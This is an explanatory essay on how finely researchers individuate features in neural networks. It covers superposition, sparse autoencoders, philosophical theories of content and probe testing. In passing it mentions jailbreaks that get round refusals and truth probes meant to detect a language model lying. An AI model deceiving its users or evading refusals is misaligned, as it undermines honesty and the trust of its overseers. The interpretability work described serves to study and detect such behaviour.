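# How Finely to Individuate Features in Neural Networks

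## What a feature is, and why the count depends on the definition

In neural network research, a feature is one of the units into which researchers break down what a network represents, such as a curve in an image, the name of a city, Arabic text, or a positive tone. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for these units, tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal structures and computations. Researchers in the field have extracted millions of features from large language models, but they still disagree about when two candidates are the same feature. For example, a network might represent dogs and greyhounds with one internal state for both, two separate states, or a general dog state plus a small correction for the breed. The number of features depends partly on the network and partly on what the person counting means by "feature".

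### Activations and directions

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation, which the next layer takes as its input. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for every token at every layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, the layers share a running total called the residual stream. Each component reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore write the activation at any layer as the sum of the numbers that initially represented the token and everything that earlier components have added.

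A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the *d* numbers. Some of these patterns carry meaning. Word embeddings, for example, are the lists of numbers a model uses to encode words. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives approximately the embedding of "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

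The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state it, each feature has its own direction W, and when several features are present in strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Only this last step is linear. Whether a photograph contains a dog snout is a very nonlinear function of its pixels. One reason to expect networks to represent features as directions is that a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in a single step. Elhage and colleagues also remark in passing that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature.

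In its weak form, the hypothesis is that some or many features are directions; in its strong form, it is that all or nearly all of them are. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an August 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, draws this distinction and describes the weak form as well supported and the strong form as speculative. The evidence that Barez and colleagues collected two years later supports the same assessment, and their counterexamples to the strong form include features spread over curved surfaces, or manifolds. Having several dimensions does not by itself make a feature a counterexample. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread treats additive behaviour as the more fundamental property, and a feature with several dimensions could still behave additively.

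### More features than dimensions

Counting features would be easy if each had its own neuron. A neuron is a single coordinate of the activation in a layer where some operation acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the coordinates from other directions. The residual stream has no such operation. If we rotate its space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, the network computes exactly what it did before, so we have no reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

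Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Because the directions overlap slightly, one active feature also registers weakly as several others. This interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time.

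Elhage and colleagues observed this in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four features, arranged in two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. A calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows that training can favour a polysemantic neuron even when nothing is in superposition. Suppose that four equally common and mutually exclusive properties, A to D, each predict a different next token, and that the network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts correctly when A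 is present and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. A and B then count as one feature if features are defined by what the neuron distinguishes, but as two if they are defined by the properties of the data.

### Probes, ablation and steering

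Researchers often test whether an activation carries information about a property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers intervene on the activation. In ablation, they remove a candidate feature's contribution and observe what changes in the output. In steering, they add or strengthen the candidate's direction and check whether the behaviour shifts accordingly.

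Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a model's refusal of harmful requests to illustrate what different kinds of evidence can show. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there, but the layer may play no part in producing it. An intervention that changes the refusal rate has an effect on the prompts tested, but this doesn't show that it has isolated *the* refusal mechanism or that it would have the same effect on a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals).

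### Sparse autoencoders

Probes require a researcher to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not, and for this reason it has become the standard instrument for producing lists of candidate features. It is a second, smaller model, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation **x** into a longer list **z**, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

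**z** = ReLU(E(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

**x̂** = **b** + z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ

E is a matrix of learned weights, **b** and **c** are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each of the *m* units is a latent. The number zᵢ is how strongly latent *i* is active, and the vector **d**ᵢ, its decoder direction, is what the latent adds to the rebuilt activation for each unit of strength. Training minimises, on average over a large set of activations,

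‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, penalises activity, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the first. Researchers usually fix every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking all the z values and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the SAE any sparser.

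The L1 penalty is known to weaken latents that should be fully on. Newer designs avoid this, for instance by keeping only the *k* largest entries of **z** (Top-k) or by giving each latent a learned threshold below which it stays at zero (JumpReLU). Anthropic, whose researchers wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, has since switched to a JumpReLU method.

None of these designs reveals how many features there are, because the experimenter picks *m* before training. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The larger dictionaries tend to split a latent from a smaller one into several narrower latents (feature splitting). According to Barez and colleagues, between a tenth and a half of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE may never or hardly ever fire, and others duplicate one another. A latent is therefore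 only a candidate for a feature, and the number of latents is not a count of the network's features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though the similar latents they found in different models inclined them towards the former.

### Vehicles and contents

Recent papers still define "feature" in incompatible ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as human-interpretable properties that activations encode. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word only for the units of an SAE and treats their relation to human concepts as an open question.

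The meaning of "feature" also shifts within single papers, as a philosopher shows in the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* Elhage and colleagues imagine an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for one visual feature, such as "a left-facing curve". Here the feature is something in the picture. Later they write that curve detectors turn up reliably in vision models "and so are a feature", but a curve detector is a neuron. Philosophers have long distinguished the *vehicle*, the thing inside the system that does the representing (here the neuron), from the *content*, which is what it represents (here the curve).

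*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends distinguishing vehicles from contents because this separates research into what networks represent from research into which internal structures do the representing. The number of vehicles can also differ from the number of contents. If neurons in two different layers both fire for left-facing curves and for nothing else, there are two vehicles and one content. A well-known neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, so it is one vehicle with two contents. Refusal may be another content with several vehicles. Researchers have found a direction they can use to steer a model towards or away from refusing, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures in the same model may represent refusal too.

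Features can also be counted by computational role, the job a vehicle does in the network's processing. The DeepMind researcher's essay on the 'strong' feature hypothesis gives the example of a variable that counts how often a loop has run. A direction in a network could represent such a counter, which would give it a precise job even though it corresponded to nothing in the input. When a vehicle has both a role and an apparent content, the two can suggest different ways of individuating it. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, the same researcher found several latents that helped to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Over the whole dataset, many of them fired most strongly on something more specific. Their shared role in that piece of processing groups them together, even though their strongest examples make them look like different features.

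Someone who asks "one feature or two?" may therefore be counting vehicles, contents or roles, and the correct count can differ among them.

### The competing definitions

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and did not fully commit to any. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. They object that this is too broad, because cat and car seem to be features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. Joshi and colleagues are just as permissive about what in the network can be a feature. They define a feature as a subspace of the network's representation and treat whether it means anything as a separate, empirical question. This definition is clear, but even a plane contains infinitely many lines, so features can't be counted until someone determines which subspaces mean something.

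One could instead require that a feature be a property people can understand. This definition fits the famous examples, and it makes the count depend on human vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues object that AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, may well rely on chemical structures that nobody yet understands, and it would be odd to deny that those are features. Familiar words don't reliably determine the count either. The DeepMind researcher asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of the breeds. Still, the requirement is hard to drop. Barez and colleagues define a concept so that it need not have any natural human description, but a page later they use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts.

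When writing their paper, Elhage and colleagues took a feature to be a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because curve detectors appear repeatedly in capable vision models. The definition also allows properties that have no human name, since it depends on what networks learn rather than on what people recognize. Elhage and colleagues admit that it is slightly circular. It also doesn't determine how many features there are, because it doesn't specify how large "sufficiently large" is. If only networks above a certain size dedicate a neuron to greyhounds, the number of features grows with the size of the imagined network. The definition also assumes that the world is already divided into properties that a large network could find, an assumption questioned in the essay on the strong hypothesis. This matters for safety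 work because some researchers have proposed listing all of a network's features and checking whether each is safe. They would first need to specify how finely to divide features, since "all" has no settled meaning otherwise.

People in the field also often define features as the primitives of the algorithm that the network implements, much as variables are the primitives of a computer program. This definition counts features by their role in the algorithm. It is probably the definition that most people would like to use and the hardest to apply, because a network need not implement one clean algorithm, and researchers may not recognise the algorithm if it does. Even for a small network trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face), the list of primitives changed as researchers revised their explanation. They first checked one block on every possible input and concluded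 that it multiplied sines and cosines, which described the result but not how the block achieved it. A later hypothesis was that the block approximated two squares, (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4, whose difference is the product xy. Further work showed that it was approximating an integral.

### Eggs and cubes

A toy example shows how much the number of features can vary for the same activations. A network classifies pictures of single objects, each a red or blue egg or cube. It labels a red egg "regg", a red cube "rube", a blue egg "blegg" and a blue cube "blube". Researchers examine one layer on twenty pictures and find two perpendicular unit vectors, **u** for colour and **v** for shape. A red cube produces **u** + **v**, a red egg **u** − **v**, a blue cube −**u** + **v** and a blue egg −**u** − **v**. The activations also contain faint traces of other properties, since bleggs tend to be furry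 and blubes slightly translucent.

The number of features in the layer depends on how we define a feature. The obvious count is two, colour and shape, and if the next layer reads each of them separately, these are the variables of the network's program. We can equally well list four features, one for each kind of object, with exactly one active for any picture. Or we can list twenty, one for each picture, and reproduce every activation perfectly, including the effects of details such as fur.

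Training an SAE will not necessarily produce the obvious answer. Ignoring the faint traces, a dictionary built on properties needs four latents, for red, blue, cube and egg, because latents cannot go negative. Two of these are active for every picture, each at strength 1, so the L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) is 2. A dictionary built on objects also has four latents, but only one is active at a time, at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so the object dictionary has the lower loss, even if somebody wrote the network's weights by hand to compute with colour and shape. A dictionary with only two latents, red and cube, and the blue egg as its baseline also has an average penalty of 2 when the four kinds of object are equally common.

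In this example, the property and object dictionaries happen to be the same size. With three colours and three shapes, a case the DeepMind researcher considers, the property dictionary has 6 latents and the object dictionary has 9. With ten colours and ten shapes, they would have 20 and 100, but the longer list would not describe a richer network.

Each description has its use. Colour and shape give the shortest account of the computation. If the network reads them separately, they are also the best guide to untested inputs. The four objects suit case analysis, which software testers call equivalence partitioning. If the network's internal states are alike within each kind of object and clearly different between kinds, someone checking whether small changes to a picture can fool the network has four cases to examine instead of every possible picture. The twenty pictures amount to verification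 by enumeration, which is reasonable when the inputs are few enough to list but doesn't predict how the network will handle a twenty-first picture. A description this fine may be the right one where a network has memorised its answers, as language models probably have with the birthdays of celebrities.

Williams and colleagues argue from cases in biology that the search for one true decomposition is a mistake. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is real, and a decomposition of a network should likewise be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The example of the eggs and cubes partly supports this view. All three lists are accurate on the twenty pictures, so it would be pointless to argue over which one gives *the* number of features. On other inputs, however, the lists can imply different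 facts about the network. Suppose that the network is shown a red sphere and the layer produces **u** alone, which indicates red but no particular shape. In terms of properties, this is a fully red object, while in terms of objects, it is half a rube and half a regg. A later layer that reads colour would respond at full strength, but one that requires a definite rube or a definite regg might not respond at all. Researchers can test by experiment which kind of later layer the network has.

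## Deciding how precisely to state what a feature represents

Suppose researchers find a direction in a vision model that is active for every test picture containing a rabbit and for no others. They will probably label it "rabbit", but "long-eared animal with a short tail" and "part of a rabbit" may fit the same pictures equally well. All three labels treat the direction as a single vehicle but give it different contents. It is an open question whether anything about the network makes one label right and the others wrong, or whether researchers just prefer the shortest. Philosophers asked the same question about words, and then about the brains of frogs, long before anyone asked it about artificial networks.

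### Hearts, kidneys and rabbits

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) compared the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with a heart also has a kidney and vice versa, the two terms apply to the same animals but still differ in meaning. Gottlob Frege had similarly argued that "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" name one planet in different ways. Properties that hold of the same things are called coextensive. If a machine put all the animals with hearts into one pen, it would also put all the animals with kidneys there, and nobody could tell from the contents of the pen which organ the machine detects. Quine added that, for most purposes, coextensiveness is as close to sameness of meaning as we need.

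In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) went further with the case of a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. The speakers assent to "Gavagai" when a rabbit is present and dissent when none is. The linguist will translate the word as "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" and "stage of a rabbit" (a brief slice of the animal's life) fit the evidence equally well. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, or whether there are one or two, but only after translating the words for "same" and "one", and a different translation of those words can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai".

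Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is correct. This claim is stronger than saying the linguist cannot find out, and it remains controversial. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, lists attempted counterexamples by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor. In a later passage quoted in *Quine’s indeterminacies* (2013), Quine explained that linguists choose "rabbit" anyway because they assume that a short expression probably refers to an enduring, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against a contrasting background. People who label directions in vision models seem to make much the same assumption.

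### Frogs, cows and the disjunction problem

Frogs catch flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things, and they will also snap at a pellet. The state in the frog's visual system that triggers the snap could therefore represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. One way to choose is by what causes the state. On what Fodor called the crude causal theory, which the chapter *Covariance II* sets out, a mental symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it. But things other than cats sometimes cause the symbol for cats. If foxes at dusk reliably do so, the theory implies that the symbol means "cat or fox at dusk", and that an animal that takes a fox for a cat has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Fodor with naming this the disjunction problem in 1984 (a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B").

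An online dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, applies the problem to neural networks. In its example, an image-denoising network receives a noisy picture of a cow at night, its "horse" vector becomes active, and the network fills in a horse. The network was right if the vector's content is whatever activates it, here "horse, or cow at night", but wrong if the content is just "horse". In the second case, a researcher who collects inputs that activate the vector may mistake the network's errors for evidence that the vector is polysemantic. Similarly, the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and car fronts could have two contents or one disjunctive content, and the same inputs activate it either way.

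A reader's comment on the dialogue suggests looking at what the observer predicts next. Suppose someone sees a shape at night and is about to switch on a torch. If they think brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely, they have the concept "horse or cow". If they confidently expect a horse and then see a cow, they were wrong. This is a good test when the state leads to predictions that differ between the candidate contents. It doesn't help with the frog if the frog responds to flies and pellets in the same way.

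In 1981, Fred Dretske tried to improve on the causal theory by using information. In his account, a state carries the information that something is F if, given the state and the background conditions, the thing is certain to be F. Such information is nested, so a state that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Dretske took the most specific item as the content, which gives "square" rather than "rectangle". This rule fails when two properties coincide by law, because each is then nested in the other. The account also rules out error, since a state that carries the information that a horse is present never occurs without a horse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske also appealed to function to separate the causes that determine content from the incidental ones.

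### The partition of inputs

We can work out exactly which distinctions a neural network's processing could support. Let h(x) be the activation that a layer produces for an input x in a domain D. Two inputs x and y belong to the same cell exactly when h(x) = h(y), and these cells form a partition of D.

A property F cuts across a cell when some x in the cell has F and some y in it lacks F, even though h(x) = h(y). If the rest of the network depends on the input only through h, every later activation, including the output, is the same for x and y. A claim that the layer represents F throughout D therefore relies on a distinction that the network has already lost. For example, without the faint traces of other properties, the layer that responds to red and blue eggs and cubes would have a partition of four cells, one for each kind of object. "Furry" would cut across the cell of blue eggs, and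 later layers could not recover which blue eggs were furry.

A content claim can also be too fine even if it doesn't cut across any cell. If F and G are coextensive in D, they pick out the same inputs and therefore the same cells. A probe that reads F perfectly from the activations reads G equally well, and any correlation between the activations and F also holds for G. This yields the coarse-grained principle that if a network gives two properties the same internal state on every input in a domain, nothing in its processing over that domain favours one content over the other. On a domain of ordinary animals, "heart detector" and "kidney detector" would be two descriptions of the same fact about the network.

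The argument requires that h include everything that later layers can read. In a transformer, h must therefore cover the residual stream at every token, because later layers also read other tokens. For a single neuron or latent, the partition shows only which distinctions that unit could carry, and the network may carry the others elsewhere.

The partition also sets only an upper limit on how fine a content claim can be. Two different photographs almost always produce slightly different activations, so in a large layer nearly every cell may contain a single input. This doesn't show that the layer represents every difference between photographs. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the example of a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, and whose downstream neurons treat every rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter can read the colour from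 the neuron, but the rest of the system can't, because the next stage merges the cells that the neuron had kept separate. Since later stages can merge cells but never split them, researchers should look at the distinctions that survive into the processing they want to explain. They may treat two numerically different states as equivalent if they have the same downstream effect.

### Red and round

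A network with two input bits is enough to show how much the description of a feature depends on the domain. The bit *r* is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and the bit *s* is 1 for round and 0 for square. The training set contains only red circles, with target output 1, and blue squares, with target output 0. Each of the four networks below solves the training task perfectly.

| Input | In training? | "Red": *r* | "Round": *s* | "Red and round": *rs* | Average: (*r* + *s*)/2 |
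|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Blue circle | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |

All four networks partition the training inputs in the same way, separating the red circle from the blue square. Their partitions differ once the red square and the blue circle are included. The "red" network groups the red circle with the red square, while the "round" network groups it with the blue circle. The "red and round" network puts the red circle in its own cell and the other three inputs in another. The averaging network has three cells, with the red square and the blue circle sharing one. Researchers need to test both inputs missing from training, because the red square alone would not distinguish the "round" network from the "red and round" network, as both output 0 for it.

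None of these networks ever distinguishes red from round in training, but they may still be able to. The weights of the "red" network already determine what it will output for a red square, even if nobody ever shows it one. Quine made the same point about an American nickel with an Indian's head on the front and a buffalo on the back. A novice and an expert both believe that all Indian nickels are buffalo nickels. If they were shown a doctored coin with an Indian's head on the front and a different design on the back, the novice might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, whereas the expert would call it a fake. By Quine's test, the two terms already differ in meaning for the novice because of how he would respond to such a coin, even though he will never see one. They have the same meaning for the expert because no such experience would lead him to accept one term and reject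 the other.

For some other pairs of contents, no input fits one but not the other. A red disc and a red ball seen from the front produce the same two bits, so nothing in any of the four networks could make "disc" a better label than "ball". For a network that only detects whether rabbits are present in photographs, inputs probably can't separate "rabbit" from "undetached part of a rabbit" either, since a photograph that shows one shows the other. If the network also counted, and output "one" for a rabbit with two visible ears, "rabbit" would be the simpler interpretation. Quine would reply that we could reinterpret the counting as well.

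A researcher who writes "this latent represents red" should therefore say which inputs the claim covers. If it covers only the training inputs, it is no better supported than "this latent represents round", but if it covers all four inputs, it is a substantive claim that two more runs of the network would test.

### What selection and learning can add

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea all hold that a state's content depends on its function, but they disagree about how function determines content. The dialogue on misrepresentation explains Millikan's version using the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Our ancestors' hearts did both, but only the pumping helped them survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. Selection can therefore distinguish between properties that always occur together. Millikan's defenders can likewise argue that the frog's ancestors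 survived because what they swallowed was food, not because it was dark. On this view, the frog's state represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error.

This is the best argument against the coarse-grained principle, and it also applies to artificial networks. Suppose the person who labelled the red circles and blue squares looked only at colour. Then redness caused the labels, and roundness merely accompanied it. On a view like Millikan's, one could say that even the network that computes "round" has the function of detecting red, and malfunctions when it outputs 1 for a blue circle.

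One reply is that the history itself permits several descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the rival account of the frog, in which selection favoured eyes that locate black dots, and snapping at black dots got the frog flies because flies look like them. Both accounts fit everything that happened. A further difficulty is that two networks with the same training data can compute different things, so the data cannot explain the difference. Let a network output *w*₁*r* + *w*₂*s*, and train it by gradient descent on squared error. Blue squares always produce 0, so only red circles matter, and their error is

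(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)²

The derivative of this error is 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1) for both weights, so every training step changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. A network that starts with both weights at 0 ends with both at ½, which is the average. One that starts at 0.6 and 0 ends at 0.8 and 0.2, so it outputs 0.8 for a red square and 0.2 for a blue circle. The starting weights, which nothing selected, determine how the network treats the two unseen inputs.

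Millikan's approach still supplies a standard of error, which the partition cannot. It matters what the labels were for when we ask whether the network is mistaken about a blue circle. But we need the network's weights to predict what it will do with one, and a content that we inferred from the labels could mislead us.

Neander ties content more closely to the mechanism. Philosophers have worried that a state which seems to represent green might instead represent "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and seen before 2040, or blue and seen after 2040, so the two properties coincide until then. According to Heemskerk, Neander answers that a grue detector would need a green detector, a blue detector and a clock to switch between them, so a system without a clock doesn't detect grue. The same reasoning favours "small dark thing" over "fly" in an animal that cannot tell the difference. This is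 a convincing way to choose between contents, but it doesn't conflict with the coarse-grained principle. A system without a clock would still respond to green in 2041, so its mechanism shows how it would behave on a wider domain than the one observed. If two properties coincide on every input the system could receive, the mechanism gives no reason to prefer either.

For Shea, a state represents the condition whose relation to it, such as correlation, explains how the system achieves the results that evolution or learning stabilised. This explains why an animal that represents the location of food succeeds when it is right and goes hungry when it is wrong. In the two-bit example, however, "it detected red" and "it detected round" explain the network's success on the training inputs equally well, unless we consider how the labeller worked. If the training set had included red squares and blue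 circles, a network that succeeded on all of them would have treated the two properties differently, so we could identify the content from its present processing without appeal to history.

Mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, gives the same tie. Heemskerk's *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (2024) drops the historical notion of function and uses a state's present role to narrow the candidate contents. It then takes the content to be the item in the environment with which the state shares the most mutual information. If the two training inputs are equally common, the output of any of the four networks shares exactly 1 bit with red and 1 bit with round. If all four inputs are equally common, the "red" network's output shares 1 bit with red and none with round. The "red and round" network's output shares about 0.31 bits with each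 property and 0.81 with their conjunction. The measure therefore picks the right content, but only when the domain is wide enough.

Philosophers still disagree about what theories of this kind have achieved. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation in which three philosophers took it as accepted wisdom that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's author disagreed, and thought that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress.

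### Content as the scientist's gloss

Frances Egan thinks that the search for the one true content is misguided. As Heemskerk reconstructs her argument, a theory in cognitive neuroscience is complete once it specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the external conditions that reliably accompany its internal states. Statements about content are a gloss that connects the theory to what readers care about. A scientist who finds a state that accompanies faces could describe its content as "face", "face-like shape" or "two dots above a curved line". She picks "face" because it is the easiest to understand, much as Quine's linguist chose "rabbit". Picking another description would not change the explanation of how the mechanism works.

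In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond also asks how talk of representation helps scientists, without trying to define the relation between a state and its content. One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers describe its pin-and-slot device as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. This description helps them model how the parts move, whether or not the device "really" represents the moon. A label for a direction in a neural network could be worth using for the same reason, if it helps researchers predict what the network will do.

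Heemskerk defends realism while accepting Egan's conditions for content to be part of the explanation: scientists must identify states partly by their contents, and a natural relation, not convenience, must determine those contents. His test case is a 2017 study of face recognition in macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who described each face with 25 numbers for shape and 25 for appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. Each face cell computes a dot product between these 50 numbers and the cell's own preferred axis. Most of the relevant cells in one region respond to shape, and most of those in another respond to appearance. Both groups perform the same kind of computation, and Chang and Tsao distinguish them by what they encode. Heemskerk answers the objection that dot products with different axes are different mathematical functions by arguing that the numbers in an axis are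 arbitrary until we know which aspects of a face they correspond to.

That answer is persuasive for "shape" and "appearance", but it does not extend to "face". Heemskerk limits contents to what earlier stages can encode and later stages can decode, and he requires scientists to define them technically. "Shape", for example, means particular combinations of landmarks on the face. The study gives no technical definition of "face", so he concedes that calling the cells representations of faces is a gloss. He also regards any remaining indeterminacy as harmless if the competing descriptions pick out the same phenomena. His realism is therefore close to the coarse-grained principle on the question of grain. Chang and Tsao's account of how the rest of the macaque's brain decodes the cells is still a hypothesis, because their study mainly showed what researchers could decode. Decoding by later stages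 is easier to investigate in an artificial network, where researchers can inspect every later layer. Williams and colleagues point to work by Harding that turns philosophical criteria for content into practical tests for such networks.

### One state, several contents

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue that researchers' interests help to determine content even when the candidate contents vary independently. They use an experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues (2013), in which monkeys watched moving red and green dots and, depending on a cue, judged either the main direction of motion or the main colour. Most of the neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of variables, but the population as a whole had nearly perpendicular directions for motion and colour. Hacohen and Vishne give a miniature version with two neurons:

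*n*₁ = ½X + ½Y

*n*₂ = ½X − ½Y

Recovering X or Y requires both neurons, since *n*₁ + *n*₂ = X and *n*₁ − *n*₂ = Y. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that one state of the population has two contents.

Hacohen and Vishne then argue that representation is exclusive, meaning that to represent X is to represent only X. A state with the content "red or moving left" is correct about a green dot that moves left, so its content is not "red". If representation is exclusive, a single state can represent both X and Y only relative to different things, much as someone could be legally married to one person in one country and to another person elsewhere. Hacohen and Vishne deny that two biological functions can play the part of the two countries, because nature supplies both functions together. In their view, only a researcher who attends to one function and ignores the other can make the state represent X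 alone.

The argument depends on treating the whole population as the vehicle. Hacohen and Vishne do so because no single neuron tracks X or Y, but a vehicle can also be a direction across several neurons. The direction for the sum of *n*₁ and *n*₂ then carries X, and the direction for their difference carries Y. Each direction has one content, and a later neuron can read either with a weighted sum. If one later circuit reads the sum and another reads the difference, the network separates the two contents regardless of what the researcher is studying. The researcher's interests would matter more if nothing in the network read the two directions separately.

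Having two contents is also different from having an indeterminate content. When X and Y vary independently, the partition that the two neurons induce supports both contents, and researchers can check each one separately. Suppose instead that X is colour, Y is shape, and every training input is either a red circle or a blue square. Then *n*₁ equals both X and Y, and *n*₂ is always 0. A researcher who looked only at those inputs would find one informative neuron and one that never fires. They would need to test a red square or a blue circle to discover that the pair can carry colour and shape separately.

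## Testing which of two correlated properties a network tracks

The red square and the blue circle showed what each two-bit network computed because they separated colour from shape. Such inputs are harder to find for most properties of interest. For example, researchers try to detect when a language model is lying by training truth probes, which predict from the model's activations whether a statement is true. But true statements also tend to be widely asserted, to be probable as text and to comply with what the user asked for, so a probe that tracks one of these other properties can easily be mistaken for a truth probe.

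### Four hundred statements

Suppose researchers test a probe on 400 statements:

| | Widely asserted | Rarely asserted |
|---|---|---|
| True | 180 | 20 |
| False | 20 | 180 |

A probe that tracks only whether a statement is widely asserted will correctly classify the 360 statements, out of 400, on which the two properties agree, so it scores 90 per cent overall as a truth probe. It scores 0 per cent on the 40 conflict cases, where the properties disagree. A probe that tracks truth would score 100 per cent on both groups. The overall scores differ by only ten points, which researchers could easily attribute to noise.

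A probe can get every conflict case wrong and still be sensitive to truth. For example, a probe might compute 0.4 × truth + 0.6 × assertion, with each property coded as +1 or −1, and answer "true" whenever the result is positive. Widely asserted truths then score 1, widely asserted falsehoods 0.2, rarely asserted truths −0.2 and rarely asserted falsehoods −1. This probe misclassifies both widely asserted falsehoods and rarely asserted truths, but among widely asserted statements it always scores the true ones higher. Researchers should therefore also compare the raw scores while holding assertion fixed.

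A full test has five steps:

1. Name the rival properties. For truth, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list rivals such as "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks".
2. Build inputs on which the rivals come apart.
3. Measure the internal state on those inputs and see which property it follows.
4. Intervene on the state and see whether the output changes as the claimed content predicts.
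5. Check that the network's errors fit the claimed content.

The order matters because researchers often use a probe to design the intervention. If the probe tracks assertion, an intervention built from it will change assertion, even if the probe is labeled as tracking another property.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns the last three steps into criteria for saying that a set of activations represents a property Z. She takes the criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete theory.

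Her *information* criterion requires the activations to carry information about Z, which they do if a probe can predict Z accurately on inputs outside its training set. This requirement is weak because activations that carried information only about assertion would meet it for truth on the 400 statements.

The *use* criterion requires the network to use information about Z in its task. The natural test is to ablate Z and see whether the output gets worse, but nobody knows how the later layers read Z. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. She considers every accurate probe that reads Z in a way the later layers plausibly could, for instance linearly. An intervention ablates Z if it makes the predictions of all these probes less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. In practice, researchers can train only a handful of probes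 and can control only for the properties they have thought of.

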